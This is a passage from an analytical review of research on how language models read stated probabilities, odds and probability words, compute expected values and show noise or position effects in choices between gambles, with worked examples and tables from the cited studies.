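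This misreading turns a/(a + b) into a/b, which is always too high, though by varying amounts. Odds of 1 to 99 are read as 1.01% instead of 1%, and even odds as 100% instead of 50%. Odds of 4 to 1 would become 400%, which the chooser should recognise as impossible. The error changes the choice only near the point of indifference, which in this example is a probability of 18.75%. The $4,000 option is better under both readings at odds of 1 to 4, and the $3,000 option is better under both at 1 to 6. An experiment that used only those odds would miss the error, because a model that misread all of them would still choose correctly.

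A chooser can also misread the direction of the odds, since bookmakers usually quote odds against an event. If it reads "4 to 1" in favor as 4 to 1 against, it mistakes an 80% chance for 20% and values the first gamble at $800 instead of $3,200.

No published study appears to test directly how language models interpret odds or very small stated probabilities when choosing between gambles. Three studies come close. In one of them, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT-4o usually bet on the more common type of box but hardly changed the size of its bets as the ratio went from 6:4 to 9:1. It may have failed to use the ratio, or it may have a habit of betting about the same amount each time.

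*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) asked 28 models what they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, whose expected value is infinite because the prizes grow as fast as their probabilities shrink. Most models bid low, as people do. They may have treated the tiny probabilities as zero, but the paper notes that they may also have learned that sensible people bid low.

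*LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted probability weighting curves to two OpenAI models. GPT-4 Turbo's curve was straight for gains, but the model overweighted low probabilities for losses. Misread percentages are a poor explanation for that difference, because a 10% chance is written the same way for gains and losses.

### Rewording a fifty-fifty gamble

The most recent evidence on equivalent wordings comes from *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in November 2026. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an abstract currency) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They asked about each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times, fitted a curve to the share of sure choices, and took the sure amount at which the curve crossed 50% as the certainty equivalent.

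To test stability, they repeated this with 37 rewordings meant to preserve the information, and with 31 versions that each added one sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday." For each set, they discarded the most extreme fifth of the results and reported the gap between the highest and lowest remaining certainty equivalents. The table also gives the standard deviation across repeats of the same prompt. All figures are in tokens, and lower figures mean more stable answers.

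| Model | Same prompt repeated | Rewordings | Added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Opus 5 is therefore the least stable of the four, although one sentence in the paper calls it the most stable. Random variation between repeated answers is unlikely to explain its 0.86 alone, because averaging over 50 answers should reduce the error in each certainty equivalent to about 0.04 tokens. But the figure isn't good evidence that Opus 5 has trouble with probability formats either, since the added sentences shifted its answers by about as much.

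Only four of the rewordings change how the prompt states a probability. They replace the second 50% with "otherwise", write 0.50, write "5 in 10 times", or describe the sure amount as a 100% chance. Most of the others change the tone, for example to legal jargon or the voice of a game-show host, or set out the options as a list or table. Two give the model the goal of collecting as many tokens as possible, which is arguably new information that a model could reasonably respond to. Discarding a fifth of 37 results removes about seven, which could include all four probability wordings if those had caused the largest shifts.

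A 50% gamble is also a very weak test of whether a model reads probabilities correctly. A model could ignore the probability and average 20 and 0, or swap the chances of winning and losing, and still get the correct value of 10 tokens. Smaller errors can go undetected too. The compression rule from the first section, which turns 80% into 66%, turns 50% into 46%. A model that read the gamble this way would value it at 9.2 tokens, so it would choose the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but take a sure 10. A risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount when the options are tied would make the same choices.

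Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that 50-50 gambles give an incomplete picture, and call for tests with very low probabilities of extreme results. Their findings show that three leading models are remarkably steady on a simple gamble, but the models could still be making any of several reading errors.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models three pairs of gambles, described either by stated probabilities or by lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly chose as an expected-value maximiser would in both formats. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1, moved much further from expected value when they saw the lists.

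A list of outcomes isn't exactly equivalent to a stated percentage, however. In the paper's example, a gamble with a 70% chance of $100 becomes a list of 20 plays with 15 wins, or 75%. If the payoffs are random draws, the share of wins in 20 plays will typically differ from 70% by about 10 percentage points. A model that counts perfectly may therefore have good reason to change its choice. Counting a long list is also harder than reading a percentage, which may account for part of the gap between the two kinds of model.

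### The chance of success or the chance of failure

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' advice changes when a chance of success is restated as the equivalent chance of not succeeding. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, in which someone was considering an action with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good result. One version gave that chance ("80% chance of success"), and another gave its complement ("20% chance of not succeeding"). Seven models, all older than those in the token experiment, had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

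The recommendation differed between the chance-of-success and chance-of-failure wordings in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini changed most often, at 63.3%, compared with 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But only 42 comparisons (0.6%) switched between "yes" and "no". In every other change, one of the two answers was "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording. A choice between two lotteries usually has no "uncertain" option, so it is unclear how many of these changes would become reversals there and how many would disappear.

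The models also rated the risk of each action from 1 to 5. Stating the chance of failure raised the rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%. In the 20% case, the failure wording puts 80% next to the bad result. The models may be reacting to the size of the printed number, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

Random variation can't account for most of the changes. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers to identical prompts disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for opposite wordings. Zhang and colleagues then stated both chances in every prompt, which reduced changes from 34.2% to 6.7%. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* recommends the same remedy for people. The reduction is useful in practice but is weak evidence about the cause, because prompts that state both chances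 in a common form will inevitably be similar.

Zhang and colleagues also told the models to identify both probabilities themselves and base their advice on them, but changes fell only to 22.8%. These models should easily be able to subtract 20% from 100%, so most of the remaining changes probably come from what the wording emphasises rather than from a failure to work out the number it leaves out.

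### Probability words

Unlike percentages, frequencies and odds, a word such as "likely" doesn't give an exact probability. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites one study in which people took "likely" to mean 72% on average, and another in which the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. If the prompt in the first choice calls a $4,000 win "likely", a risk-neutral chooser that reads this as 72% should take the sure sum, because the gamble is worth more only above 75%. One that reads it as 80% should gamble, and neither choice would be a mistake.

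Models rank probability words much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, they differed most from people on "possible", which 19 models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. When converting numbers to words and back, GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. Four smaller models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, missed by 26 to 28 points, more than if they had answered 50 every time. Asking for an explanation made most answers steadier, but it led GPT-5.4 nano to reverse the scale at least once and put "impossible" at 90%.

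Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, had nine models describe simulated forecasts in words. How well the words tracked the numbers depended on the subject of the forecast, such as cancer or gambling, so a translation between numbers and words that holds for one subject may not hold for another.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, applied Wakker's way of measuring belief to find what probability a model assigns to each word within a gamble. They offered the model a choice between a stated chance of a prize and, for example, a "likely" chance of the same prize, and varied the stated chance until the model chose each option half the time. If the model picks the stated chance in 40% of trials when that chance is 70%, and in 60% of trials when it is 80%, it treats "likely" as about 75%.

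They used this method to test whether models' attitudes to risk change when probabilities are given in words instead of numbers. They first gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries with numerical probabilities, 256 times each, and estimated three features of prospect theory: the curvature of utility, the extra weight on losses, and probability weighting. Then they replaced the numbers with the closest pairs of words, according to each model's own translations, and estimated the features again. The curvature stayed fairly stable for most models, but the weight on losses and the probability weighting changed more, especially in smaller models.

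Wang and colleagues conclude that prospect-theory parameters aren't reliable measures of a model's attitude to risk. Their evidence is strongest against the weighting curve, but several features of the design could have contributed to the shifts in the parameters. The probabilities a model assigns to the closest pair of words rarely add up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled them. If a model takes two words to mean 30% and 75%, the analysis uses 28.6% and 71.4% instead. Prospect theory also fitted two of the seven models poorly even when the probabilities were given as numbers, so changes in the parameters fitted to those models mean little. The researchers also suppressed the models' most reliable method by turning off reasoning in the open models and forbidding GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to calculate expected values.

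People might price a gamble differently when its chance of winning is given in words rather than numbers, even if they translate the words into the same numbers. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, gave 200 people lottery tickets that paid 200 pence or nothing, and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. Some saw a numerical chance of winning and others a phrase. People who took "likely" to mean close to 75% asked for about 23 pence less than people who saw "75%". "About as likely as not" lowered the price by about 14 pence compared with "50%", while the differences at 1%, 25% and 99% were not statistically significant.

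Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of not knowing the exact odds. Someone may guess that "likely" means 75% and still worry that it means 60%. This is a coherent reason to pay less and doesn't involve misreading the word. If models are also ambiguity-averse, the translations that Wang and colleagues measured reflect both the probability a model assigns to a word and its aversion to the word's vagueness.

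### What a change of answer shows

A change in choice is easier to interpret when the two formats are exactly equivalent. A fixed preference between lotteries depends on their payoffs and probabilities, and rewriting 80% as "8 in 10" changes neither. If the rewrite shifts the model's choices more than repeating the same prompt does, the wording has influenced them, and a fixed preference alone can't explain the answer in either format.

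It is harder to say which answer is closer to the model's real attitude, if it has one, because different explanations can predict the same choices. Suppose a model acts as if "80%" had a weight of 66% and "8 in 10" a weight of 80%. It may take probabilities at face value but misread "80%" as 66%. Or it may read "80%" correctly and underweight it, following the compression rule, but misread "8 in 10" as 93%, which the same rule turns into 80%.

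Trusting the format that brings the model's choices closest to expected value assumes that the model is risk-neutral, which is in dispute. Taking the majority answer across formats worked well in Atta-Duncan's problems because they had correct answers. With preferences, the majority answer could come from three formats that the model misreads in the same way, even if it reads a fourth correctly. Ranking and conversion tests in each format are a better guide. If the model can't correctly rank "8 in 10" against 90%, its choices in that format deserve less trust.

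A model that gives the same answer in every format may still handle the probabilities wrongly in all of them. Its answers would also match if it always took the sure sum, whatever the probabilities, or if it converted each format to the same internal number and then distorted that number, as the compression rule does.

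## Arithmetic: combining probabilities with payoffs

A model that has read the numbers correctly still has to combine them. The main example hides some of this work, because each gamble has only one prize. Suppose instead that the choice is between $3,000 for sure and a lottery with a 70% chance of $4,000 and a 30% chance of $1,000. A risk-neutral chooser multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the products:

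0.7 × $4,000 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $2,800 + $300 = $3,100.

It then compares the total with $3,000 and chooses the lottery. The total is only $100 higher, so an error of a little over 3% is enough to change the choice.

| Step | Possible error | Resulting choice |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | Calculates 0.3 × $1,000 as $30, for a total of $2,830 | Sure $3,000 |
| Add | Leaves out the second product, for a total of $2,800 | Sure $3,000 |
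| Compare | Treats $3,000 as more than $3,100 | Sure $3,000 |
| Apply | Gets $3,100, then takes the sure sum out of habit | Sure $3,000 |

All four errors look like risk aversion. Errors that overvalue the lottery go unnoticed here because they don't change the choice. A chooser that calculates 0.3 × $1,000 as $3,000 values the lottery at $5,800 and correctly takes it. If the sure sum were $3,200, the same error would make the chooser look risk-seeking. An experiment in which the sure sums are all slightly below the expected value will therefore make a chooser that miscalculates look risk-averse.

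The sure $3,000 is also the right choice for some choosers. With square-root utility, the lottery is worth 0.7 × √4,000 + 0.3 × √1,000 ≈ 53.8, and the sure sum is worth √3,000 ≈ 54.8. If a chooser with this utility took the lottery by mistake, a researcher grading by expected value would mark the choice as correct. To identify a calculation failure, the researcher has to know which standard the chooser was using, or specify one in the question.

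### Scoring the sum and the choice separately

Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) did both kinds of scoring in *STEER*, a multiple-choice exam in economic rationality. They gave it to 14 models that are now old, up to GPT-4 Turbo. *STEER* divides rational choice into 64 abilities and has questions for 49 of them. The abilities include computing expected utility and maximising it, which means picking the option where it is highest.

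A wrong answer to a computing question is an error whatever the model's attitude to risk. The answer key for the choosing questions assumes that the model should be risk-neutral, so an answer that differs from the key is an error only if that assumption is right. Raman and colleagues adopted the assumption as a simple reference point and don't argue that it is right in every situation.

They also mapped which abilities depend on which. Choosing the best gamble, for instance, depends on calculating an expected value and finding the largest of several numbers. Their "dependency robustness" measure takes each prerequisite on which a model scores lower than on the advanced ability, and adds up the gaps. If a model scores 0.6 on choosing, 0.4 on calculating and 0.7 on finding the largest number, the total is 0.2. A high total suggests that the model chooses well without mastering the steps, so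 it might fail if the wording changes.

Models almost always did worse on the advanced abilities than on the prerequisites. GPT-4 Turbo closed about three quarters of the gap between guessing and a perfect score on the most basic questions, but only about half at the levels that include simple choices between gambles. Its choices between gambles were worst when the options were medical treatments. These errors did not consistently favour risky or safe options, so a special attitude to medical risk is unlikely to be the cause. Raman and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model treat medicine as a sensitive subject.

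### Knowing the odds without using them

GPT-4o's flat bets may be a failure at the last step, applying the result. In the game used in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, and the player can see how many are red and how many are blue. The player guesses the colour of its box and stakes 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their score, winning that amount if right and losing it if wrong. GPT-4o picked the more common colour almost every time, but its stakes generally stayed below 50%, even when nine of the ten boxes were the same colour.

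If the chosen colour has probability p, each point staked gains 2p − 1 points on average. That is 0.2 points at 6:4 and four times as much, 0.8 points, at 9:1. A risk-neutral player should stake the maximum in both cases, because the average gain is always positive. Staking the same share at every ratio, as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did at about 90%, is therefore not an error in itself.

But GPT-4o's stakes were too low for a risk-neutral player, and a cautious player should stake more when the odds are better. With logarithmic utility, for example, the ideal stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of the score. The table gives the best of the five permitted stakes for each type of player.

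| Ratio of boxes | 6:4 | 7:3 | 8:2 | 9:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral player | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Player with logarithmic utility | 25% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The human participants behaved like the second player, staking about 25% when the ratio was weak and much more when it was strong. Moderate stakes that barely change with the ratio are hard to explain by either kind of utility. They aren't random either, since GPT-4o's pattern persisted across 19 variations of the task, including different temperatures (the setting that controls randomness), rescaled scores and medical scenarios.

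GPT-4o was given the probabilities and used them to pick a colour, but hardly used them to set its stake. Picking a colour is easier, because it only requires knowing that 6 is more than 4. It is unclear from the bets whether GPT-4o skipped the calculation for the stake or did it and didn't use the result. Asking it for the average gain at each ratio would help to distinguish these two explanations.

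### Reasoning models and conversational models

Training may affect whether a model calculates at all. In their study of stated probabilities and payoff lists, Ge and colleagues also compared the choices of the 20 models and 360 people with those of a simulated chooser that always maximises expected value. They varied the format, the order of the gambles in each of the three pairs, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. For each version, they recorded how often a model chose a given gamble in ten attempts, then measured how strongly these shares correlated with the simulated chooser's choices.

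The correlations were between 0.86 and 1 for three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues class as conversational. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers chose gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

A low correlation can have causes other than bad arithmetic. The order of the gambles strongly affected the conversational models' choices, and a model that always took the first option would have a correlation of about zero even if it could multiply perfectly. Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices. With stated probabilities, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Chat had the same utility curvature (0.86) and almost the same probability weighting (0.81 and 0.82). They differed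 in how reliably they chose the option that the fitted theory rated higher, which suggests that they differed in consistency rather than in their attitudes to risk.

But three pairs of gambles can't determine these parameters precisely. GPT-5.1 and the open reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think both belong to the group closest to expected value, for which curvature and weighting should both be 1. The fitted curvature and weighting were 0.87 and 0.81 for GPT-5.1, and 1.33 and 1.16 for Olmo-3-7B-Think, yet each set reproduced its model's choices almost perfectly. Ge and colleagues warn against treating the parameters as exact.

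The better evidence on training comes from three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B, which each have a conversational version and one of the same size trained for mathematical reasoning. In every pair, the mathematical version was much closer to expected value, so size can't explain the difference. The researchers also examined the Olmo models after each stage of training. The later stages had no systematic effect, so the researchers suspect that the first stage, in which a model learns from worked examples, accounts for most of the difference.

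This makes mathematical training a likely cause of the gap, but leaves open how it works. The training could make a model calculate more accurately, or make it more likely to calculate before answering. It could also teach the model to treat every gamble as a maths problem with one right answer, which would change the standard it uses to choose without improving its calculations.

### Showing the options together and writing out the reasoning

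Mikaelson and colleagues varied how easy the calculation was while keeping the gamble the same. They asked fifteen OpenAI models, in three sizes from each of five generations between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6, to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount. One comparison presented the eleven sure amounts either together in one prompt or each in a separate conversation. In the other, the models either wrote out their reasoning or answered immediately. The models' built-in reasoning modes were off throughout.

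The early generations were closer to risk-neutral when they saw the amounts together and when they wrote out their reasoning. These differences mostly shrank in later generations, as the models became more risk-neutral overall. The average certainty equivalent for the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 is effectively risk-neutral on this measure, because a risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie switches between 9 and 10 tokens.

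Progress was less steady in the smaller models. For example, GPT-5.4 nano's certainty equivalent was 7.06, down from 8.97 for the first nano model. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more able and more inclined to calculate expected value, and that the list and the written reasoning helped older models do so. Inclination seems more important here, because the only calculation is half of 20, which GPT-4 could surely do without writing it down.

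The list may also have helped models without requiring any calculation. It ran from 5 to 15 tokens, with the expected value at the midpoint, so a model that switched halfway down would look risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues guarded against a similar risk elsewhere by presenting sure amounts one at a time, to stop models from using the range as a reference point.

Their analysis of written reasoning is more direct evidence about arithmetic. They collected 13,538 answers in which older and newer models from seven families had chosen the option with the lower expected value, mostly in realistic scenarios about subjects such as farming or pensions. Two models from other developers classified the reasons for these choices. Miscalculation explained at most 5% of each model's choices, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%. Most models stated an expected value in at least 93% of their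 answers. The older models had usually given the details of the scenario more weight than the expected value.

Arithmetic errors are therefore a poor explanation for these choices, as long as the written reasoning reflects how the models decided. However, the gambles were all fifty-fifty, and the models could write out their reasoning before answering. Errors could be more common when the probabilities are harder to calculate with or the models have to answer immediately.

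In 82 answers, the model calculated something other than the plain expected value, such as the growth of an investment after compounding. GPT-5.6, for instance, considered a fund with equal chances of returning 12% or 2% a year for ten years. It calculated 0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 2.16 times the original investment, instead of an average annual return of 7%. The first screening marked such answers as wrong, so the researchers moved them to a separate category. In 53 of the 82, the model still chose the option with the higher expected value.

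### A model trained only on arithmetic

Calculation could also create a bias even when every individual sum is correct. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, tested whether human-like attitudes to risk can come from learning to calculate expected values. They trained Arithmetic-GPT, a very small language model with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations such as 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93. The training data included no sentences or human choices.

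In the "realistic" training set, each number appeared about as often as it does in everyday life, with many probabilities near 0 or 1 and many small amounts of money. In the "uniform" set, all probabilities and amounts were equally common. Other versions randomised the signs of the answers, so models could no longer learn correct arithmetic from the equations.

After training, Zhu and colleagues fed the model the expected-value sums for gambles from earlier experiments with people. They extracted its hidden states, or *embeddings*, for each sum and used these in a regression to predict how many people chose each gamble. The table gives the share of the variation in human choices that each method explained in two datasets, choices13k and the smaller cpc18.

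| Method | choices13k | cpc18 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 70.8% | 65.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform numbers | 69.3% | 63.2% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers with randomised signs | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0% | 28.4% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% | 43.9% |

When the researchers reduced the probability embeddings from realistic training to one dimension, the embeddings fell roughly along the weighting curve from prospect theory, with middling probabilities squeezed together. The embeddings of amounts flattened out as the amounts grew, like the utility of a risk-averse person. Training on arithmetic can therefore produce something that looks like probability weighting in a system with no preferences.

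Zhu and colleagues suggest that errors in calculating expected value could be the main reason people depart from it. The table makes their evidence for that claim look stronger than it is. The predictions came from a regression on Arithmetic-GPT's embeddings, not from choices the model made. Because the researchers fitted that regression to human choices, it could have learned people's biases from the data. It also had hundreds of inputs, while prospect theory has only a few parameters.

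The uniform version had fewer human-like distortions in its embeddings, but it predicted people's choices in both datasets almost as well as the realistic version, so the curves may have little to do with the model's success. Correct sums mattered, particularly in cpc18, but they may have helped only by giving the regression a better record of the numbers.

The study also included LLaMA-3-70B, a much larger general-purpose model. Embeddings from its reading of the gambles explained 66.2% of the variation in choices13k, but its own choices explained only 14.2%. A regression on a model's embeddings may give very different results from the model's own choices, so even a curved embedding wouldn't show that those choices have the same curve.

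### Supplying the calculation

The simplest way to rule out errors in calculating expected value is to state it in the prompt. If the prompt gives the lottery's expected value as $3,100, the model no longer has to multiply or add, although it could still compare the expected values wrongly or ignore them. This control helps with choosers that decide by expected value, but it is little use for the square-root chooser, which needs the expected utility instead.

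A calculator is more neutral because the model still has to set up the calculation. It prevents slips in multiplication and addition, but not mistakes in the setup. The record of the model's entries can also help explain its answer. Entering only 0.7 × 4,000 would show that it had left out the second prize, while entering square roots would suggest that it was using a different standard.

Researchers can also ask for the calculation in a separate call, a new conversation with no memory of the first. If they don't show the model the result before it chooses, its original choice is unaffected. A correct answer then shows that the model can do the calculation, but not that it did so when choosing. If they do show it the result before it chooses, the control works much like printing the expected value.

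Raman and colleagues tried a related method, asking models to explain their reasoning either in a separate call before the choice or in the same call as the choice. Both versions improved every model's overall performance. One set of questions, closely related to the common-ratio pattern, tested whether models avoid the certainty effect, the tendency to overrate sure outcomes. On these questions, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.079 to 0.508, where zero is the level of guessing.

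### Correcting a mistake or changing the rule

Writing an explanation may have changed GPT-4 Turbo's standard for choosing as well as its arithmetic. Someone who prefers certainty might take the sure $3,000 by instinct, then feel obliged to take the lottery after writing that its expected value is $3,100. Printing the expected value in the prompt could have the same effect, because giving only one statistic implies that it is the one to use. In either case, a changed choice would not prove that the first answer was a calculation error.

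Some evidence supports this objection. In Mikaelson and colleagues' realistic scenarios, telling a model that its goal was to maximise the quantity at stake sometimes changed its choices substantially. This instruction does none of the arithmetic, so it must have worked by changing or clarifying the model's aim.

Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them away from it again. If explanations helped mainly by giving models space to calculate, the mathematical explanation should have helped at least as much. One sentence leaves little space for calculation, so asking for it may help by pushing the model towards a choice that is easy to justify.

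However, other interpretations are possible. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training become wordier, but no more rational, when asked for mathematics. The study also didn't control whether models wrote their explanations before or after choosing, and an explanation written afterwards can't have helped with the calculation.

Other evidence shows that models don't always choose by expected value, even when they have calculated it or been given it. Many of the older models in the analysis of written reasoning calculated it and then chose the option where it was lower. Mikaelson and colleagues also ran an experiment on fifty-fifty gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million, and stated the expected value in every prompt. Claude Sonnet 5's certainty equivalent was still about 10% below the expected value at the lowest stakes and 24% below it at the highest.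 Arithmetic errors can't easily explain this caution. But the experiment had no prompts without the expected value, so we can't tell whether the model would have been even more cautious without it.

Varying the difficulty of the arithmetic is one way to separate correction from persuasion. A lottery with a 71.3% chance of $3,917 and a 28.7% chance of $1,070 is almost the same as the one at the start of this section and also has an expected value of about $3,100, but the arithmetic is harder. A model with a fixed attitude to risk should therefore make nearly the same choices in both versions.

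Suppose a model chooses the easy version over the sure $3,000 in 60% of trials and the hard version in 40%, and that printing the expected value raises both to 80%. The model probably needed no help with the easy version, so persuasion could explain that 20-point rise. The hard version rises by 40 points, and the extra 20 points suggest that the printed number also replaced a calculation the model had got wrong or skipped. This assumes that the number is equally persuasive in both versions. It might be more persuasive in the hard one, where the model has no total of its own to compare it with.

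Another test is to give the model a number that favours the other option. For a chooser with square-root utility, the original lottery has a certainty equivalent of about $2,890, less than the sure $3,000. The prompt could include this figure and explain how it was calculated. If the model takes the lottery when given $3,100 and the sure $3,000 when given $2,890, it is probably following whichever standard the prompt supplies. If it takes the lottery in both cases, and did badly only when it had to do the arithmetic itself, a calculation failure is the better explanation.

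## Random answers, position bias and recording errors

Even when a model reads the numbers and does the sum correctly, the way it answers, or the way a program records the answer, can misrepresent its preferences. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may take the sure $3,000 in one conversation and the gamble in the next. Its answer may also depend on which option comes first in the prompt. Either randomness or option order can produce the common-ratio pattern in a model whose preferences are consistent.

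### From scores to answers

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or *logit*. Suppose it has to answer with the letter A or B, and the two letters have logits a and b. Leaving other tokens aside, it picks A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(a − b)/τ]).

Here τ is the *sampling temperature*. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 2 between the logits in A's favor gives A an 88% chance. Halving the temperature raises that to 98%. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of picking the letter with the higher logit approaches 100%, while a very high temperature brings the chance of either letter close to 50%.

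Economists have long used the same formula, the *logit choice rule*, to describe people. They assume that a person's utility for each option receives a random shock and that the person picks the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the rule describes one-token answers exactly. Sampling a token gives the same probabilities as adding τ × ε to each logit, where each ε is a random draw from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and picking the token with the highest total. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but anyone can read the logits of an open model.

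The proof covers only the step from logits to answers. To treat logits as utilities, Buchanan and Foster also assume that the gap between two logits is a constant, κ, times the difference between the options' utilities. Nothing in a model's design guarantees this. The rule stops being exact when a model reasons before it answers, because the reasoning is random too and may settle the answer before the model writes the final letter.

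### A reversal from noise alone

Consider the chooser with square-root utility, who prefers the $3,000 option in both of the main example's choices. In the first choice, its utilities are 54.8 for the sure sum and 50.6 for the gamble, a gap of about 4.2. Cutting the probabilities to a quarter cuts the gap to a quarter as well, or about 1.05. If one unit of noise equals 2.1 units of utility, the gaps are 2 and 0.5 noise units, and the logit rule gives

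1/(1 + e⁻²) = 88.1% and 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁵) = 62.2%

as the chances of taking the $3,000 option. If the chooser faces each choice in a separate conversation, the answers are independent and we can multiply their probabilities.

| | Then takes the 25% chance of $3,000 | Then takes the 20% chance of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the sure $3,000 | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| Takes the 80% chance of $4,000 | 7.4% | 4.5% |

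The common-ratio pattern appears in 33.3% of pairs and the opposite reversal in 7.4%, even though the chooser's underlying preferences satisfy expected utility. The chooser makes more mistakes in the second choice because less is at stake there, and this produces the imbalance. A researcher who expects random errors to produce both reversals equally often could easily mistake the imbalance for a real preference for certainty.

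The direction of the imbalance depends on which option the chooser prefers. If it prefers the $4,000 option by the same margins, the common-ratio pattern appears in 7.4% of pairs and the opposite reversal in 33.3%. Noise could therefore hide a slight preference for certainty in a model that is otherwise close to risk-neutral. Lowering the temperature reduces the problem. At half the noise, the square-root chooser shows the common-ratio pattern in 26.4% of pairs and the opposite reversal in 1.3%, and without noise it shows neither.

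### Whether the noise stays constant

This calculation assumes that the noise is the same size in both choices, and Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that the result depends on this assumption. In the model they favour, the value of money fluctuates, so the chooser finds $4,000 more attractive on some occasions than on others. Cutting the probabilities to a quarter then shrinks the fluctuations and the gap by the same factor, so the chooser takes the $3,000 option 88.1% of the time in both choices. Each of the two possible reversals appears in 10.5% of pairs.

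They object to constant noise because it can make a chooser pick a lottery that is worse in every respect, and because the chooser's preferences at any given moment almost certainly violate independence. These are good reasons to doubt constant noise as a theory of rational people. But the sampling noise in a model's one-token answers is constant, because the temperature doesn't depend on the prompt.

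It is less certain that the logit gap shrinks to a quarter. Buchanan and Foster estimated κ for seven open models, first from pairs of investments chosen to differ widely in risk and return, then from random pairs. If κ were constant, the two estimates should match, but the second was between 7% and 47% higher. Perhaps logits respond less than proportionally to large differences in value. If so, the gap in the first choice would be less than four times the gap in the second, and noise would produce a smaller imbalance. For an open model, a researcher can check this by reading the logits in both choices.

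### Choices and valuations in people

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) made noise a serious challenge to the human evidence in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*. They asked 900 people for valuations as well as choices. In the main example, a participant would name the sure amount that is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, then the prize that makes a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Expected utility requires the two amounts to be equal, and for the square-root chooser both are $2,560. Someone who overrates certainty would name a lower amount the first time.

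The valuations showed no systematic common-ratio preference. McGranaghan and colleagues showed that when the same people chose between lotteries, noise could produce the common-ratio pattern even in those whose valuations showed no such preference. This doesn't mean that people obey expected utility apart from noise. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) explored a wider range of lotteries and found regularities that the leading alternatives to expected utility can't explain.

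Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that random errors can also bias average valuations. Suppose the square-root chooser's utilities contain noise with a standard deviation of 5. The chooser squares a utility to name an amount, so an overestimate raises the amount by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Its average certainty equivalent is $2,560 + 5² = $2,585. For the prize, dividing by the 25% chance makes the noise four times as large, so the average is $2,560 + 20² = $2,960. Comparing these averages would suggest a preference for certainty that the chooser doesn't have. Counting how often each amount is the larger one avoids this problem, provided that the errors are symmetric and independent.

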